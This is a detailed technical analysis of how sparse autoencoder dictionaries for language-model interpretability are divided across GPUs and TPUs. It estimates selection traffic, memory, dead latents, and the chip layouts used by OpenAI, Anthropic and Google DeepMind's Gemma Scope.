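| Latent shards | Candidates per shard | Shards that overflow on a given token | Winners lost per token, out of 128 | Gathered without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 0.003% | 0.0004 | 512 MiB |
| 32 | 8 | 2% | 1.0 | 2 GiB |
| 64 | 4 | 5% | 4.6 | 4 GiB |
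| 128 | 2 | 8% | 13 | 8 GiB |

At eight shards, the cap has almost no effect, because only about 36 of 131,072 tokens would have an overflowing shard. At 128 shards, the cap excludes a tenth of the top k latents on every token, and weaker latents take their place. A capacity factor of 4 would reduce the loss to about half a latent per token and raise the gathered data to 256 MiB.

Most of the 13 lost winners are among the weaker ones. Each shard sends its two largest values, so a winner is lost only if at least two larger ones are on the same shard. Under the random model, a token's tenth-strongest winner is lost 0.2% of the time and its weakest 26% of the time. The replacements come mostly from the next twenty or so latents in the ranking, whose values should be close to the original cutoff. The reconstruction therefore probably suffers less than a loss of 10% of the winners suggests.

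The model is probably too optimistic, because some latents fire on a large share of tokens and each regularly takes up one of its shard's places. In OpenAI's dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, the two densest latents were active on about 40% and 35% of tokens. When such a latent is active, its shard would overflow 26% of the time instead of 8% if it had room for two candidates. The effect would be larger for a nested dictionary if a single shard held all of the smallest level.

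### Two ways to apply the cutoff

If a truncated gather misses any of the true top k latents, the cutoff it gives is too low. If the shards apply this cutoff only to the candidates they sent, exactly k latents remain active, but the missed ones are not among them. If they apply it to all of their own pre-activations, all of the true top k stay active, because the cutoff is below their values. Some weaker latents also pass, so more than k are active.

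In the small example, the cutoff of 3 would keep 9, 7 and 6 on shard A and 8 and 3 on shard B, which makes five latents instead of four. With 128 shards and k = 128, about 147 latents are active per token under the random model. Gao and colleagues do not say which version they use.

Either version makes the dictionary depend slightly on the hardware it was trained on. A dictionary trained on 128 shards and later run on one GPU with plain TopK would activate somewhat different latents than it did in training. Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction improves when a trained TopK dictionary uses slightly more active latents than its training k, then gets substantially worse as the number increases further. This suggests that a small mismatch is tolerable, but they tested a change in k, and a per-shard cap also changes which latents can be active. Their ablations cover dead latents, initialization,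 the encoder bias and decoder normalization, but not the capacity factor.

### What OpenAI's cap can mean at 512 shards

The literal rule breaks down for OpenAI's largest dictionary, which used 512-way sharding. With k = 128, each shard would be allowed

```
2 × 128 / 512 = 0.5 candidates per token
```

and with k = 32, another value in their GPT-4 experiments, only 0.125. The description of the parallel set-up does not give the k of the 16-million-latent run. A plain per-token rule would work only if k was at least 256.

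There are several other possibilities.

- The code may round up to one candidate per shard. Each token would then have 512 candidates, and the gather would take 256 MiB. Under the random model, about 15 of 128 winners would be lost per token, or 1 of 32.
- The cap may apply to a group of tokens. For 256 tokens and k = 128, a shard could send its 128 largest values from the whole group, along with the token each one belongs to. Random differences between shards would mostly even out over that many tokens.
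- The number 512 may count all the devices in a grid. Eight data shards with 64 latent shards each would allow four candidates per shard and lose 4.6 winners per token. The natural meaning of "512-way sharding" is 512 latent shards, though, and this is the reading used in the earlier memory estimates.

The paper's wording is ambiguous between these, and they lead to different numbers of lost winners. Reproducing the training run would require the value of k and the selection code as well as the capacity factor.

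### An exact method with less traffic

The all-gather takes a lot of communication and compute because every device receives every candidate and then repeats the same search for the cutoff. The devices could divide this work by tokens. Each shard would still find its local top k for the whole batch, but it would then send the candidates for the first B/S tokens to device 1, those for the next B/S tokens to device 2, and so on, in an all-to-all exchange. Each device would find the cutoffs for its tokens and share them with the others in an all-gather of one number per token.

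For k = 128 and 131,072 tokens, each device receives 64 MiB of candidates and 0.5 MiB of cutoffs, regardless of the number of shards. This is half the traffic of the capped version, and it drops none of the top k latents. With 512 shards, each device exchanges 128 KiB messages of candidates with 511 others, so start-up delays could matter.

Gao and colleagues write that they could improve on their truncation, but only by modifying NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs. They don't name the improvements, and they describe only the all-gather. They may have considered an all-to-all and found it too slow at that scale. In theory, though, there are other ways besides the cap to keep the traffic from growing with the number of shards.

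General tools for splitting tensors across GPUs don't necessarily select the top k efficiently. OpenMOSS builds its trainer on DTensor, a part of PyTorch that lets a program treat pieces on different GPUs as one tensor. The OpenMOSS guidelines warn that some PyTorch operations handle these tensors incorrectly, run slowly or use extra GPU memory, and that the code then has to work on the local pieces directly. They don't specify whether TopK is one of these operations. In the million-latent example with eight shards and k = 128, gathering the whole tensor before selecting would move 1,024 times as much data as the exact method.

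### BatchTopK needs only one cutoff

BatchTopK compares pre-activations across the whole batch, so a single number separates the winners from the rest, instead of one number per token.

The exact method also works with B × k in place of k. Each shard sends its B × k largest values, and the devices find the (B × k)-th largest of all the values sent. This misses none of the top B × k values, for the same reason as before, and the traffic is still 512 MiB for eight shards and k = 128. The block-by-block training step that chanind-goodfire uses on one GPU relies on the same principle, with blocks of latents in place of shards.

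A capacity factor is much safer here than with TopK. A batch of 131,072 tokens has 16.8 million winners, so each of eight shards gets 2.1 million on average, with random variation of less than 0.1%. Frequently active latents cause larger imbalances. With 128 shards and k = 128, each shard gets an average of one winner per token, so a single latent that is active on 40% of tokens would raise its shard's total by 40%. A factor of 2 leaves room for this, but a factor of 1.1 does not.

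The devices can also find the cutoff without exchanging any candidates. Each device counts how many of its pre-activations exceed a trial value, and an all-reduce adds up the counts. If the total is above B × k, the devices raise the trial value and count again.

With histograms, the shards can find the cutoff in two rounds of communication. Positive fp32 numbers keep the same order when their 32 bits are read as integers. In the first round, the shards count their positive values by the upper 16 bits, which gives 65,536 groups, and sum the counts across shards to find the group that contains the cutoff. In the second round, they count the values in that group by the lower 16 bits, which determines the cutoff exactly. The two all-reduces take about 1 MiB in total with 8-byte counts, for any k and any batch size. Each shard scans its pre-activations twice but does not need to sort them.

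The same idea is less attractive for TopK, because every token would need its own histogram.

In a grid with several data shards, TopK selects each token's latents within one row of latent shards, so the rows don't need to communicate. BatchTopK selects latents across the full batch, so the rows do need to communicate. If each row selects latents from only its own part of the batch, the result changes, but for large batches the change should be small. Suppose the batch is shuffled and the number of latents that a token would use has a standard deviation of 20. The average over 16,384 tokens would then have a standard deviation of about 0.16 latents.

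The threshold used after training also has to be the same on every device. A short PyTorch example by Sam Stevens stores this threshold with the dictionary and falls back to ReLU if it is still zero. In the Goodfire runs, the threshold is a running average with a rate of 0.01. If all shards receive the same cutoff at each step, each can update the average separately and get the same result. If each row of a device grid selects its own top latents, the rows also have to average their cutoffs.

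### Rules that need no selection

ReLU and JumpReLU treat each latent independently, so the devices don't need to exchange data between the encoder and decoder steps. With eight shards and Gemma 2 2B, choosing JumpReLU over exact TopK would avoid 22% extra traffic, but this advantage is minor compared with the difficulty of controlling the number of active latents. The saving is larger with hundreds of shards if the alternative is an exact all-gather.

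A dictionary can also use TopK during training and a fixed threshold afterwards. *Llama Scope* (2024), OpenMOSS's set of dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, converts its TopK dictionaries to JumpReLU variants. Each device can then apply the threshold to its own latents without comparing them with those on other devices.

Gao and colleagues found that replacing TopK with one fixed threshold after training gave equally good reconstructions when the average number of active latents was below the training k, but worse ones when it was above. The difference disappeared when they trained with a second loss term, weighted by 1/8, that measures the error of reconstructing the activation from the 4k largest latents. They call this Multi-TopK.

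Under latent sharding, Multi-TopK needs four times as many candidates as TopK. For k = 128 and eight shards, the exact all-gather would grow to 2 GiB. One gather is enough, because each shard's top 512 candidates include its top 128, so every device can find the cutoffs for both 128 and 512 from the same list. But the shards have to sum a second reconstruction.

Training with a changing k has a similar effect. *Llama Scope* introduces a K-annealing schedule, which OpenMOSS's code repository, *Language Model SAEs*, describes as gradually reducing the number of active latents during training. The selection traffic is proportional to k, so it is highest in the early steps. A step with k = 1,024 would gather eight times as much data as one with k = 128, and a program has to reserve memory for the larger amount.

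### The second selection, for dead latents

OpenAI's auxiliary loss uses a second TopK to select the top k_aux dead latents. The pre-activations are already computed, so each shard only has to mask out those of its live latents and run the selection again.

Selecting latents for the auxiliary loss can need more traffic than the main selection. Gao and colleagues set k_aux to a power of two near half the activation dimension. With 131,072 tokens and eight shards, an exact all-gather for their usual value of 512 takes 2 GiB, four times as much as for k = 128. For Gemma 2 2B, the rule gives 1,024 and therefore 4 GiB. A capacity factor of 2 would reduce these to 512 MiB and 1 GiB. Gao and colleagues don't say whether they cap this selection too. They attribute the low 10% overhead to both losses sharing the encoder's forward pass, an explanation that covers arithmetic but not communication.

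Exact selection matters less for the auxiliary loss, which is used only during training. Each shard could choose its own k_aux/S largest dead latents (64 per shard in the example with eight shards) without communicating with the others. The result would differ from the exact selection if the strongest dead latents were concentrated on a few shards. Nobody appears to have compared the two methods, but this would be easy to do on a narrow dictionary, where one GPU can compute both.

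Gao and colleagues also report that the auxiliary loss very occasionally becomes NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation) at large scale, and that they then set it to zero. All shards have to make the same decision, or some would apply the auxiliary gradient while others skipped it. The all-reduce for the auxiliary reconstruction usually ensures this, because a NaN on one shard makes the sum NaN on all of them.

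## What have OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed about their largest runs?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the activation width D of the language model on which it trained its largest dictionary, so the memory for the weights can only be given as a multiple of D. OpenAI's paper gives more detail on how training was divided across GPUs, and Anthropic has written more about preparing the data.

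### OpenAI's 512 shards

For the 16-million-latent dictionary, Gao and colleagues took activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4, feeding the model text in pieces of 64 tokens. If all 512 shards divide the latents and each one processes a whole batch of 131,072 tokens in fp32, the memory per shard is

```
latents                  16,777,216 / 512             = 32,768
pre-activations          131,072 × 32,768 × 4 bytes   = 16 GiB
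one copy of the weights  2 × 32,768 × D × 4 bytes     = 0.25 MiB × D
five copies              5 × 0.25 MiB × D             = 1.25 MiB × D
```

The fifth copy is the moving average of the weights. For a language model with D = 8,192, a value chosen only for illustration, the five copies would take 10 GiB, and the total would be 26 GiB plus any other intermediates. That would fit easily on an H100.

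It is unclear whether the 512 includes data shards, so the table compares three possible layouts, again with D = 8,192.

| Layout | GPUs | Tokens per GPU | Latents per GPU | Pre-activations | Five weight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 latent shards | 512 | 131,072 | 32,768 | 16 GiB | 10 GiB |
| 64 latent shards × 8 data shards | 512 | 16,384 | 262,144 | 16 GiB | 80 GiB |
| 512 latent shards × 8 data shards | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | 2 GiB | 10 GiB |

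Gao and colleagues remark that the pre-activations take up much of the memory, which is evidence for the layout with 512 latent shards and no data shards. One array of pre-activations is larger than the five weight copies only if a GPU processes more than 10 × D tokens at a time. With 131,072 tokens per GPU, D must be below about 13,100. With 16,384 tokens, it must be below about 1,640, which is narrower than even Gemma 2 2B. The evidence is weak because the remark may describe their runs in general and not the largest one. The paper's systems appendix gives no number format, GPU type or running time.

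### Where the tenfold speedup comes from

Gao and colleagues write that a naive implementation can be an order of magnitude slower than theirs at the largest scales. They don't break this figure down, but the sparse kernels they list account for part of it.

A dense training step multiplies a matrix by another of size F × D six times:

1. the encoder's forward pass;
2. the decoder's forward pass;
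3. the gradient for the latent activations;
4. the gradient for the decoder weights;
5. the gradient for the encoder weights;
6. the gradient for the bias that the encoder subtracts from its input.

Each multiplication takes about B × F × D operations. With the sparse kernels and the summing trick for the bias, all but the first need little compute, so the theoretical limit is a sixfold saving. If a naive program is ten times slower, at least a factor of 1.7 must come from something else, such as communication or memory access.

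A GPU reads memory in blocks of neighboring values. If a shard stores its decoder as D rows of 32,768 fp32 values, each of a latent's D weights is 128 KiB from the next, and the GPU has to fetch a separate block for each one. Gao and colleagues store the decoder transposed, so the weights of each latent lie next to each other. They also merge several operations into single kernels to reduce memory traffic.

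These savings would matter a great deal for a run of 40 billion tokens. Assuming 25 trillion multiply-adds per second per GPU and D = 8,192, the encoder's forward pass alone would keep 512 GPUs busy for about five days. A program ten times slower would need at least seven weeks. OpenAI has not published the run's duration. D is also unknown, and these estimates scale with it.

### OpenAI ran out of compute before convergence

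OpenAI fit the dictionary in memory but did not have enough compute to train it to convergence, so Gao and colleagues left it out of their main scaling series for converged dictionaries.

Their scaling results explain why compute was the tighter limit. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as F^0.65. The arithmetic per token grows in proportion to F, so

```
memory for weights      ∝ F
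tokens to convergence   ∝ F^0.65
total arithmetic        ∝ F^1.65
```

Doubling the width doubles the memory for weights but roughly triples the arithmetic. Going from 1 million to 16 million latents takes 16 times as much weight memory, 6 times as many tokens and nearly 100 times as much arithmetic. The exponent for token growth is uncertain, since Gao and colleagues describe their individual fits for GPT-4 as noisy. They also point out that the number of tokens can't grow more slowly than the number of latents forever, because the number of tokens that train each latent would approach zero.

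Full-size runs are too expensive for a team to try many settings. Gao and colleagues said on the Alignment Forum that they ran extensive small-scale tests and worked out how to scale all the relevant hyperparameters before launching the big run. For example, the largest learning rate that still converges falls as 1/√F, where F is the number of latents, so a dictionary 16 times wider needs a learning rate 4 times smaller.

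Short runs at full width would not have been a good substitute. Gao and colleagues tested their dictionaries on 61 classification tasks, measuring how well a single latent could predict the answer on each. On this test, the 16-million-latent dictionary began to develop useful latents only after about 10 billion tokens, which is a quarter of the run, or around 76,000 updates with batches of 131,072 tokens.

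### Anthropic's three dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They do not report the model's size, citing safety and competitive reasons. In fp32, the weights, gradient and two moments take 32 bytes per latent for each coordinate of the activation vector:

| Latents | One copy of the weights | Weights, gradient and moments |
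|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 8 MiB × D | 32 MiB × D |
| 4,194,304 | 32 MiB × D | 128 MiB × D |
| 33,554,432 | 256 MiB × D | 1 GiB × D |

The largest dictionary therefore needs 1 GiB per coordinate. If D were 4,096, it would need 4 TiB, which would take 52 H100s to hold, not counting pre-activations.

The choice of activations matters because memory and compute both grow with D. Templeton and colleagues trained on the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the language model reads and adds to. They chose it partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer (the block of neurons inside each layer), so the SAE needs less compute to train and run.

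The paper's main text describes the training method but not how the dictionary was divided. The only information on this is in the author contributions, which credit Adly Templeton with implementing "tensor parallelism on the SAE" so that training could run on several accelerator cards. This confirms that Anthropic split the dictionary itself and did not rely only on splitting the batch. The paper does not disclose the number of shards or whether Anthropic also used data parallelism.

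Anthropic's researchers also discussed the problem in a video roundtable. According to a summary by Strad, an AI safety blogger, their earlier SAEs ran on a single GPU, but when they moved to larger language models, they had to decide how to distribute the SAE's parameters over several. The summary gives no details of the solution.

Anthropic's loss function is easier to shard than OpenAI's. These dictionaries use ReLU with an L1 penalty, and the penalty for each latent is its activation times the length of its decoder column:

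```
penalty per token = λ Σ z_i · ‖decoder column i‖
```

Each shard holds both factors of the penalty for its latents, so it can compute their penalty gradients alone. ReLU also doesn't require selecting latents across shards, so the all-reduce of the reconstructions would be the only large exchange between devices. But ReLU doesn't fix the number of active latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, but a program that stores only active latents must leave room for tokens and training stages with many more.

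The two runs may also have had different memory bottlenecks. Templeton and colleagues refer readers to an April 2024 update for details of their training method. Gao and colleagues cite that update among earlier work that typically used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. With 4,096 tokens and 34 million latents, one array of pre-activations would take 512 GiB across all devices, compared with 8 TiB in OpenAI's run. If Anthropic kept its batches this small, the weights and their copies would have taken more memory than this array for any D above 512.

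To choose the widths and the number of training steps, Templeton and colleagues trained a series of smaller dictionaries and found the combination with the lowest loss at each compute budget. As the budget grew, the best number of latents increased somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They think their dictionaries are probably still orders of magnitude short of capturing all the features in the model. They estimate that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the language model did, so they call for more efficient methods, such as a mixture of experts, which the Switch SAE uses.

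### Shuffling 100 terabytes of activations

Anthropic has published more about preparing activations than about splitting the weights. An SAE should see tokens in random order, because neighboring tokens come from the same text and the SAE could otherwise learn patterns that depend on their order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) describes how shuffling became a bottleneck as the data grew.

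At first, Anthropic's training data fit on one GPU. When it no longer did, Anthropic divided the shuffling among K jobs, each of which wrote out 1/K of the shuffled data. Every job had to read the entire dataset, so shuffling took hours and later days. By the time of its 2023 paper on a one-layer language model, Anthropic had 100 TB of data, or 100 billion activation vectors of about 1 KB each.

They replaced this with a shuffle in several passes:

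1. Each of N jobs reads a different 1/N of the data and shuffles it in memory.
2. Each job writes its share to K files.
3. The first files from all the jobs together hold the first 1/K of the final order, the second files hold the next 1/K, and so on. Each of these groups still needs shuffling, but it is K times smaller than the original dataset.
4. If a group fits in one machine's memory, a job shuffles it there. If not, the jobs run another pass on it.

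With 100 GB of memory per job and 100 files, each extra pass increases the amount of data that can be handled by a factor of 100. Two passes are enough for 10 TB and three for 1 PB, so the 100 TB dataset needs three.

For a wide dictionary, the stored activations can be far larger than anything on the GPUs. OpenAI has not said whether it stored its activations, but 40 billion vectors at 2 bytes per value would take 80 GB per coordinate. The weights, gradient and moments of the 16-million-latent dictionary take 0.54 GB per coordinate, about 1/150 as much. With D = 8,192, the activations would take 655 TB and would also need three passes.

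Collecting example text for a finished dictionary is a second data problem. For each latent, Anthropic wants to show researchers the text that activates it most strongly and a random sample of other text that activates it. Anthropic searches 100 million tokens for these examples. For the 34-million-latent dictionary, that makes 3.4 quadrillion token-latent pairs, of which fewer than 30 billion have a nonzero activation.

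Anthropic splits this work by both tokens and latents, much like the grid of data and latent shards used in training. Each job takes one slice of the text and one slice of the latents, and keeps the K strongest tokens for each latent plus 10 × K random ones. Further jobs merge the results for each latent. Merging gives the K strongest tokens overall because each of them is also among the K strongest in its own slice, as in exact TopK selection across shards.

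The next step is to compute how each latent responds to the words around its examples. Dividing this work by latents alone worked badly because the examples for any group of latents are scattered throughout the text, and a job can't read only the parts it needs. Anthropic added a pass that goes through the text and writes the activations for each group of latents to a separate file, which a later job can process. These jobs exchange data through files, so unlike in training, none has to wait for the others during a step.

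### How much memory went to dead latents?

A dead latent takes as much memory as a live one, and the encoder still multiplies every token by the dead latent's weights. The table combines the share of dead latents that each company reported with the memory for the weights, gradient and moments. Including OpenAI's moving average of the weights would increase the memory in its row by a quarter.

| Dictionary | Dead | Live latents | Total memory | Memory for dead latents |
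|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 32 MiB × D | 0.6 MiB × D |
| Anthropic, 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 128 MiB × D | 45 MiB × D |
| Anthropic, 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 1,024 MiB × D | 666 MiB × D |
| OpenAI, 16 million | 7% | 15.6 million | 512 MiB × D | 36 MiB × D |

Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents took eight times as much memory as its dictionary of 4 million but had only 4.3 times as many live latents. If D were 4,096, the dead latents in the larger one would occupy 2.6 TiB, or the memory of about 34 H100s.

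The different sparsity rules may not explain why Anthropic's dictionary had so many more dead latents. Gao and colleagues also trained ReLU dictionaries for comparison, which generally had few dead latents, no more than their TopK dictionaries. They took steps to prevent dead latents in the ReLU runs too, resetting them four times during training on GPT-2 Small and raising the L1 penalty gradually over the first 5% of the run on GPT-4.

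The training budget may partly explain the difference in dead latents. Anthropic chose the number of steps that gave the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute. Gao and colleagues found that the best learning rate for this kind of training is about four times higher than for training to convergence. They also noticed, without testing it systematically, that lowering the learning rate late in such a run reduced the number of dead latents. However, OpenAI's largest dictionary was also not trained to convergence, and the runs differed in language model, layer and probably batch size. Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the number of dead latents.

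Deleting dead latents after training is easy and would shrink one copy of Anthropic's largest dictionary from 256 to about 90 MiB × D. Deleting them during training is riskier. In OpenAI's tests with 2 million latents on GPT-2 Small, the number of dead latents rose sharply at first and then generally fell when the run used the auxiliary loss, the matched initialization of encoder and decoder, or both. Deleting latents at the early peak would have removed some that later recovered.

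Some latents counted as dead may only fire very rarely. By the frequency rule of Templeton and colleagues, a concept that occurs once in 12 million tokens has about an even chance of getting its own latent in their largest dictionary. A latent that fires that rarely has about a 43% chance of staying silent through the 10-million-token test, if its activations are independent. The test could therefore count as dead some of the rare latents that a wide dictionary is supposed to find, though how many is unknown.

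OpenAI's auxiliary loss also acts on these rare latents during training, and Gao and colleagues point out that this sets a rough lower limit on how rarely a latent can fire. Part of the gap between 7% and 65% could therefore come from latents that the auxiliary loss made more active, whether or not they represent rare concepts.

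## How were the Gemma Scope dictionaries divided across TPUs?

Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google DeepMind has published which chips it used, how it arranged them, how long a step took, and a rule for choosing between data parallelism and latent sharding. Gemma Scope has more than 400 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of them on eight TPUv3 chips in a 4×2 grid. They trained some, especially the widest, on four (2×2×1) or sixteen (2×2×4) TPUv5p chips, which are newer and faster. All runs used fp32 and batches of 4,096 tokens.

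### Does a million-latent dictionary fit?

A v3 chip has 32 GiB of memory (Google Cloud, *TPU v3*), and a v5p chip has 95 GiB (Google Cloud, *TPU v5p*). Both have two cores, but on v3 and older chips each core has its own memory and counts as a separate accelerator (How To Scale Your Model, *How to Think About TPUs*). The 4×2 grid of v3 chips therefore behaves like 16 devices with 16 GiB each.

The widest dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B have 1,048,576 latents. The weights, gradient and two moments of one such dictionary take 112 GiB, and each array of pre-activations takes 16 GiB. If the latents were split evenly over all the chips, each chip would hold the following.

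| Layout | Chips | Memory per chip | Weights, gradient and moments | One B × F array | Arrays that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPUv3, 4×2 | 8 | 32 GiB | 14 GiB | 2 GiB | 9 |
| TPUv5p, 2×2×1 | 4 | 95 GiB | 28 GiB | 4 GiB | 16 |
| TPUv5p, 2×2×4 | 16 | 95 GiB | 7 GiB | 1 GiB | 88 |

The dictionary fits in all three layouts, but only barely on v3. A program that keeps eight large arrays, as the Goodfire code seems to, would use 30 of the 32 GiB. Dropping the first moment, which β₁ = 0 makes possible, would free another 3.5 GiB per chip.

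Data parallelism would not work at this width on v3, where each core would need 112 GiB. It would not fit on v5p either unless the program dropped the first moment, which would reduce the total to 84 GiB. Narrower dictionaries could fit. At 131,072 latents, a full copy with its gradient and moments takes 14 GiB, which would leave 2 GiB free on a v3 core.

### 45 milliseconds per batch

After optimizing the step time, Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch for a dictionary of 131,072 latents in 45 ms on eight TPUv3 chips, which they put at about 50.8% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate. At that speed, 91,000 tokens per second, the 8 billion tokens they used at this width would take about a day.

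They don't name the language model in this example, but the numbers fit Gemma 2 9B. The estimate covers the six matrix multiplications of a dense training step and counts a multiply-add as two operations:

```
operations per step = 6 × 2 × B × D × F
                    = 12 × 4,096 × 3,584 × 131,072   ≈ 23 trillion
peak in 45 ms       = 8 chips × 123 trillion/s × 0.045 s ≈ 44 trillion
```

The result is 52%, close to the reported figure. With Gemma 2 2B it would be 34%. The calculation uses Google's peak rate for bf16, but Lieberum and colleagues do not say at what precision the chips multiplied the fp32 values.

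The match also suggests that the program did all six multiplications in full, without skipping latent activations that are zero. With sparse kernels like OpenAI's, the count would have been about 4 trillion operations, or 9% of peak. A high percentage of peak therefore doesn't show that a training program is fast, because multiplications by zero count toward it.

McDougall and colleagues wrote sparse kernels for the successor project but did not find it beneficial to extend them to JumpReLU at their training scale. A likely reason is that TPU programs run best when all array shapes are known in advance, and JumpReLU does not fix the number of active latents.

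The step time also helps explain the use of v5p. If it grows in proportion to the number of latents, a million-latent step for Gemma 2 9B would take about 0.36 seconds on the eight v3 chips, and the run of 16 billion tokens would take 16 days. At the same fraction of peak performance, the run would take about nine days on four v5p chips and about two days on sixteen. The widest dictionaries could probably have been trained on v3, but slowly and with little memory to spare.

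### Why the narrowest dictionaries used data parallelism

Lieberum and colleagues used as much data parallelism as possible for dictionaries with 16,384 latents, and as much latent sharding as possible for those with 32,768 or more. They call the latter Megatron sharding, after a system for splitting the layers of language models.

Traffic between the devices can't explain the exception, because latent sharding sends less data even at 16,384 latents. With 4,096 tokens, the gradient at that size is eight times as large as the reconstruction (2F/B = 8). At 131,072 latents the ratio is 64, and summing the gradients would take about 70 ms at 100 GB per second, longer than the 45 ms step.

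The exception arises because latent sharding requires the host to send the whole batch to every device. This transfer takes the same time at any dictionary width, but narrower dictionaries need less arithmetic, so below some width the chips finish their update before the next batch arrives.

The table estimates the times for 16,384 latents on Gemma 2 9B with eight v3 chips, or 16 cores. The multiplication time comes from the 45 ms example, scaled down to this number of latents. How To Scale Your Model gives the link speeds, about 15 GB per second from the host to each chip and 100 GB per second between chips.

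| | 16 latent shards | 2 data × 8 latent shards | 16 data shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations sent to each chip | 112 MiB | 56 MiB | 7 MiB |
| Host transfer | 7.8 ms | 3.9 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Multiplications | 5.6 ms | 5.6 ms | 5.6 ms |
| Reconstruction all-reduce | 1.1 ms | 0.5 ms | none |
| Gradient all-reduce | none | 0.6 ms | 8.8 ms |
| Update in total | 6.7 ms | 6.7 ms | 14.4 ms |

The host can send the next batch while the chips work on the current one, so the slower of the two processes limits training speed. Lieberum and colleagues found that with full latent sharding, the host transfer is slower. One cause is specific to TPU v3, where each chip needs two copies of the batch because its two cores don't share memory.

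By this estimate, though, their choice of maximum data parallelism would be slower, at 14.4 ms per step with 16 data shards compared with 7.8 ms with 16 latent shards. Data parallelism would be faster only if the host link ran at about half its nominal speed or less, which is plausible because the hosts also have to fetch the batches over a network and copy them in memory. Even then, the mixed grid would be faster than either. Lieberum and colleagues do not say whether they tried a mixed grid at this width. They may have had little reason to tune the sharding, since a narrow dictionary needs only about four hours at 14.4 ms per step.

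### Applying the rule

Lieberum and colleagues recommend using the fewest data shards that make the host transfer slightly faster than the update. More data shards would only add gradient traffic.

1. Split the latents over all the devices, with no data sharding, and measure the update time on a batch that is already on the devices.
2. Measure how long the host takes to deliver one batch to every device.
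3. If the transfer is shorter, keep this layout.
4. If it is longer, use two data shards and half as many latent shards, and measure again.
5. Continue doubling the number of data shards until the transfer is the shorter of the two.

On the estimates above, 16,384 latents would need two data shards. With 32,768 latents, the update would take about 12 ms and the transfer the same 7.8 ms, so no data sharding would be necessary. With 131,072 latents, the update would take nearly six times as long as the transfer. The estimates therefore put the point where data sharding becomes unnecessary between 16,384 and 32,768 latents, which is where Lieberum and colleagues switched methods, but the link speeds are so approximate that the agreement is partly luck.

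Batch size and activation width don't affect this comparison much. The host sends B × D values per device, and the multiplications take time in proportion to B × D × F, so B and D cancel:

```
host transfer / multiplications ∝ (B × D) / (B × D × F) = 1/F
```

This is why a project can choose the split from dictionary width alone, for all layers and language models, as long as the hardware stays the same. Faster chips with the same host link move the crossover to wider dictionaries. With sixteen v5p chips, it would be at around 80,000 latents.

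Latent sharding also gives each device more tokens at a time, so a TPU does more arithmetic for every weight it loads from main memory. A v3 chip can do about 61 trillion multiply-adds per second but load only about 225 billion fp32 values per second, so each loaded weight must be used for about 270 tokens to keep the arithmetic units from waiting for memory. Each device processes 4,096 tokens under latent sharding, compared with 256 under data parallelism with 16 devices, which is just below the threshold.

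### Getting the activations off the disk

Neither way of splitting the work changes how fast a training job reads its data. One batch for Gemma 2 9B takes 56 MiB, so a job that takes 45 ms per step reads 1.2 GiB per second. This is consistent with Lieberum and colleagues' statement that training a single dictionary on the 9B model requires more than 1 GiB per second of disk reads. A dictionary with 16,384 latents that took 7 ms per step would need about 8 GiB per second.

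Lieberum and colleagues shared the reads among jobs. Jobs that train on the same layer, for example with different sparsity coefficients, request batches from a common group of servers. Each server reads its own contiguous part of the dataset and keeps a buffer of batches, replacing the oldest as it reads new ones. Training jobs run at different speeds, so each job records which batches it has processed, and the servers can go through the data again for jobs that have fallen behind. The jobs therefore don't all receive the same data in the same order, but Lieberum and colleagues considered the gain in efficiency well worth it.

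Storing activations for 8 billion tokens from one place in Gemma 2 9B takes about 100 TiB. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping them for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. They add that running the language model during training would be better if disk space or read speed were limited, or if a team knew its exact settings in advance.

### Gemma Scope 2

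Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with dictionaries for Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2025) says the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters in total. The original Gemma Scope stored about 20 PiB and produced hundreds of billions of parameters.

For single-layer dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues used the same chip layouts, sharding and batch size (4,096) as in 2024. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* lists residual-stream dictionaries with up to a million latents for every model size. Gemma 3 27B's activations have 5,376 numbers, so the weights, gradient and moments of its widest dictionary take 168 GiB. On eight v3 chips, that would leave 11 GiB per chip, enough for five arrays of pre-activations. These dictionaries probably needed v5p, although the report does not list which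 chips were used for each dictionary.

The release also includes two kinds of dictionary that cover several layers. A crosscoder reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of latents. In this release, each latent reads from one layer and writes to that layer and later ones. A cross-layer transcoder has the same structure but predicts the outputs of the language model's MLP blocks from their inputs. Google trained crosscoders on four layers of every model size, and cross-layer transcoders on all the layers of the two smallest models.

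With L layers and F latents per layer, the encoder has L × F × D weights, because each latent reads one layer. The decoder has L × F × L × D, because each latent has a separate vector for every layer it might write to. The reconstruction covers L layers, so

```
gradient / reconstruction = L·F·(L + 1)·D / (B·L·D) = F·(L + 1)/B
```

For one layer, the ratio is 2F/B. With 16,384 latents per layer and 4,096 tokens, it is 8 for one layer, 20 for four and 108 for 26. Each added layer therefore makes data parallelism less attractive, and also makes it harder to fit a full copy of the weights on each device. This is why McDougall and colleagues sharded the decoder heavily. Their appendix on sparse kernels describes training with latent sharding only.

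The host side of the rule is harder to satisfy, because the input also grows with the number of layers. A transcoder's target differs from its input, so the host has to send both. For Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers and activations of 1,152 numbers, the inputs and targets for a batch of 4,096 tokens take up 936 MiB per device. Sending them at 15 GB per second takes about 65 ms. If sparse kernels make the update much shorter than that, the host link would limit training speed.

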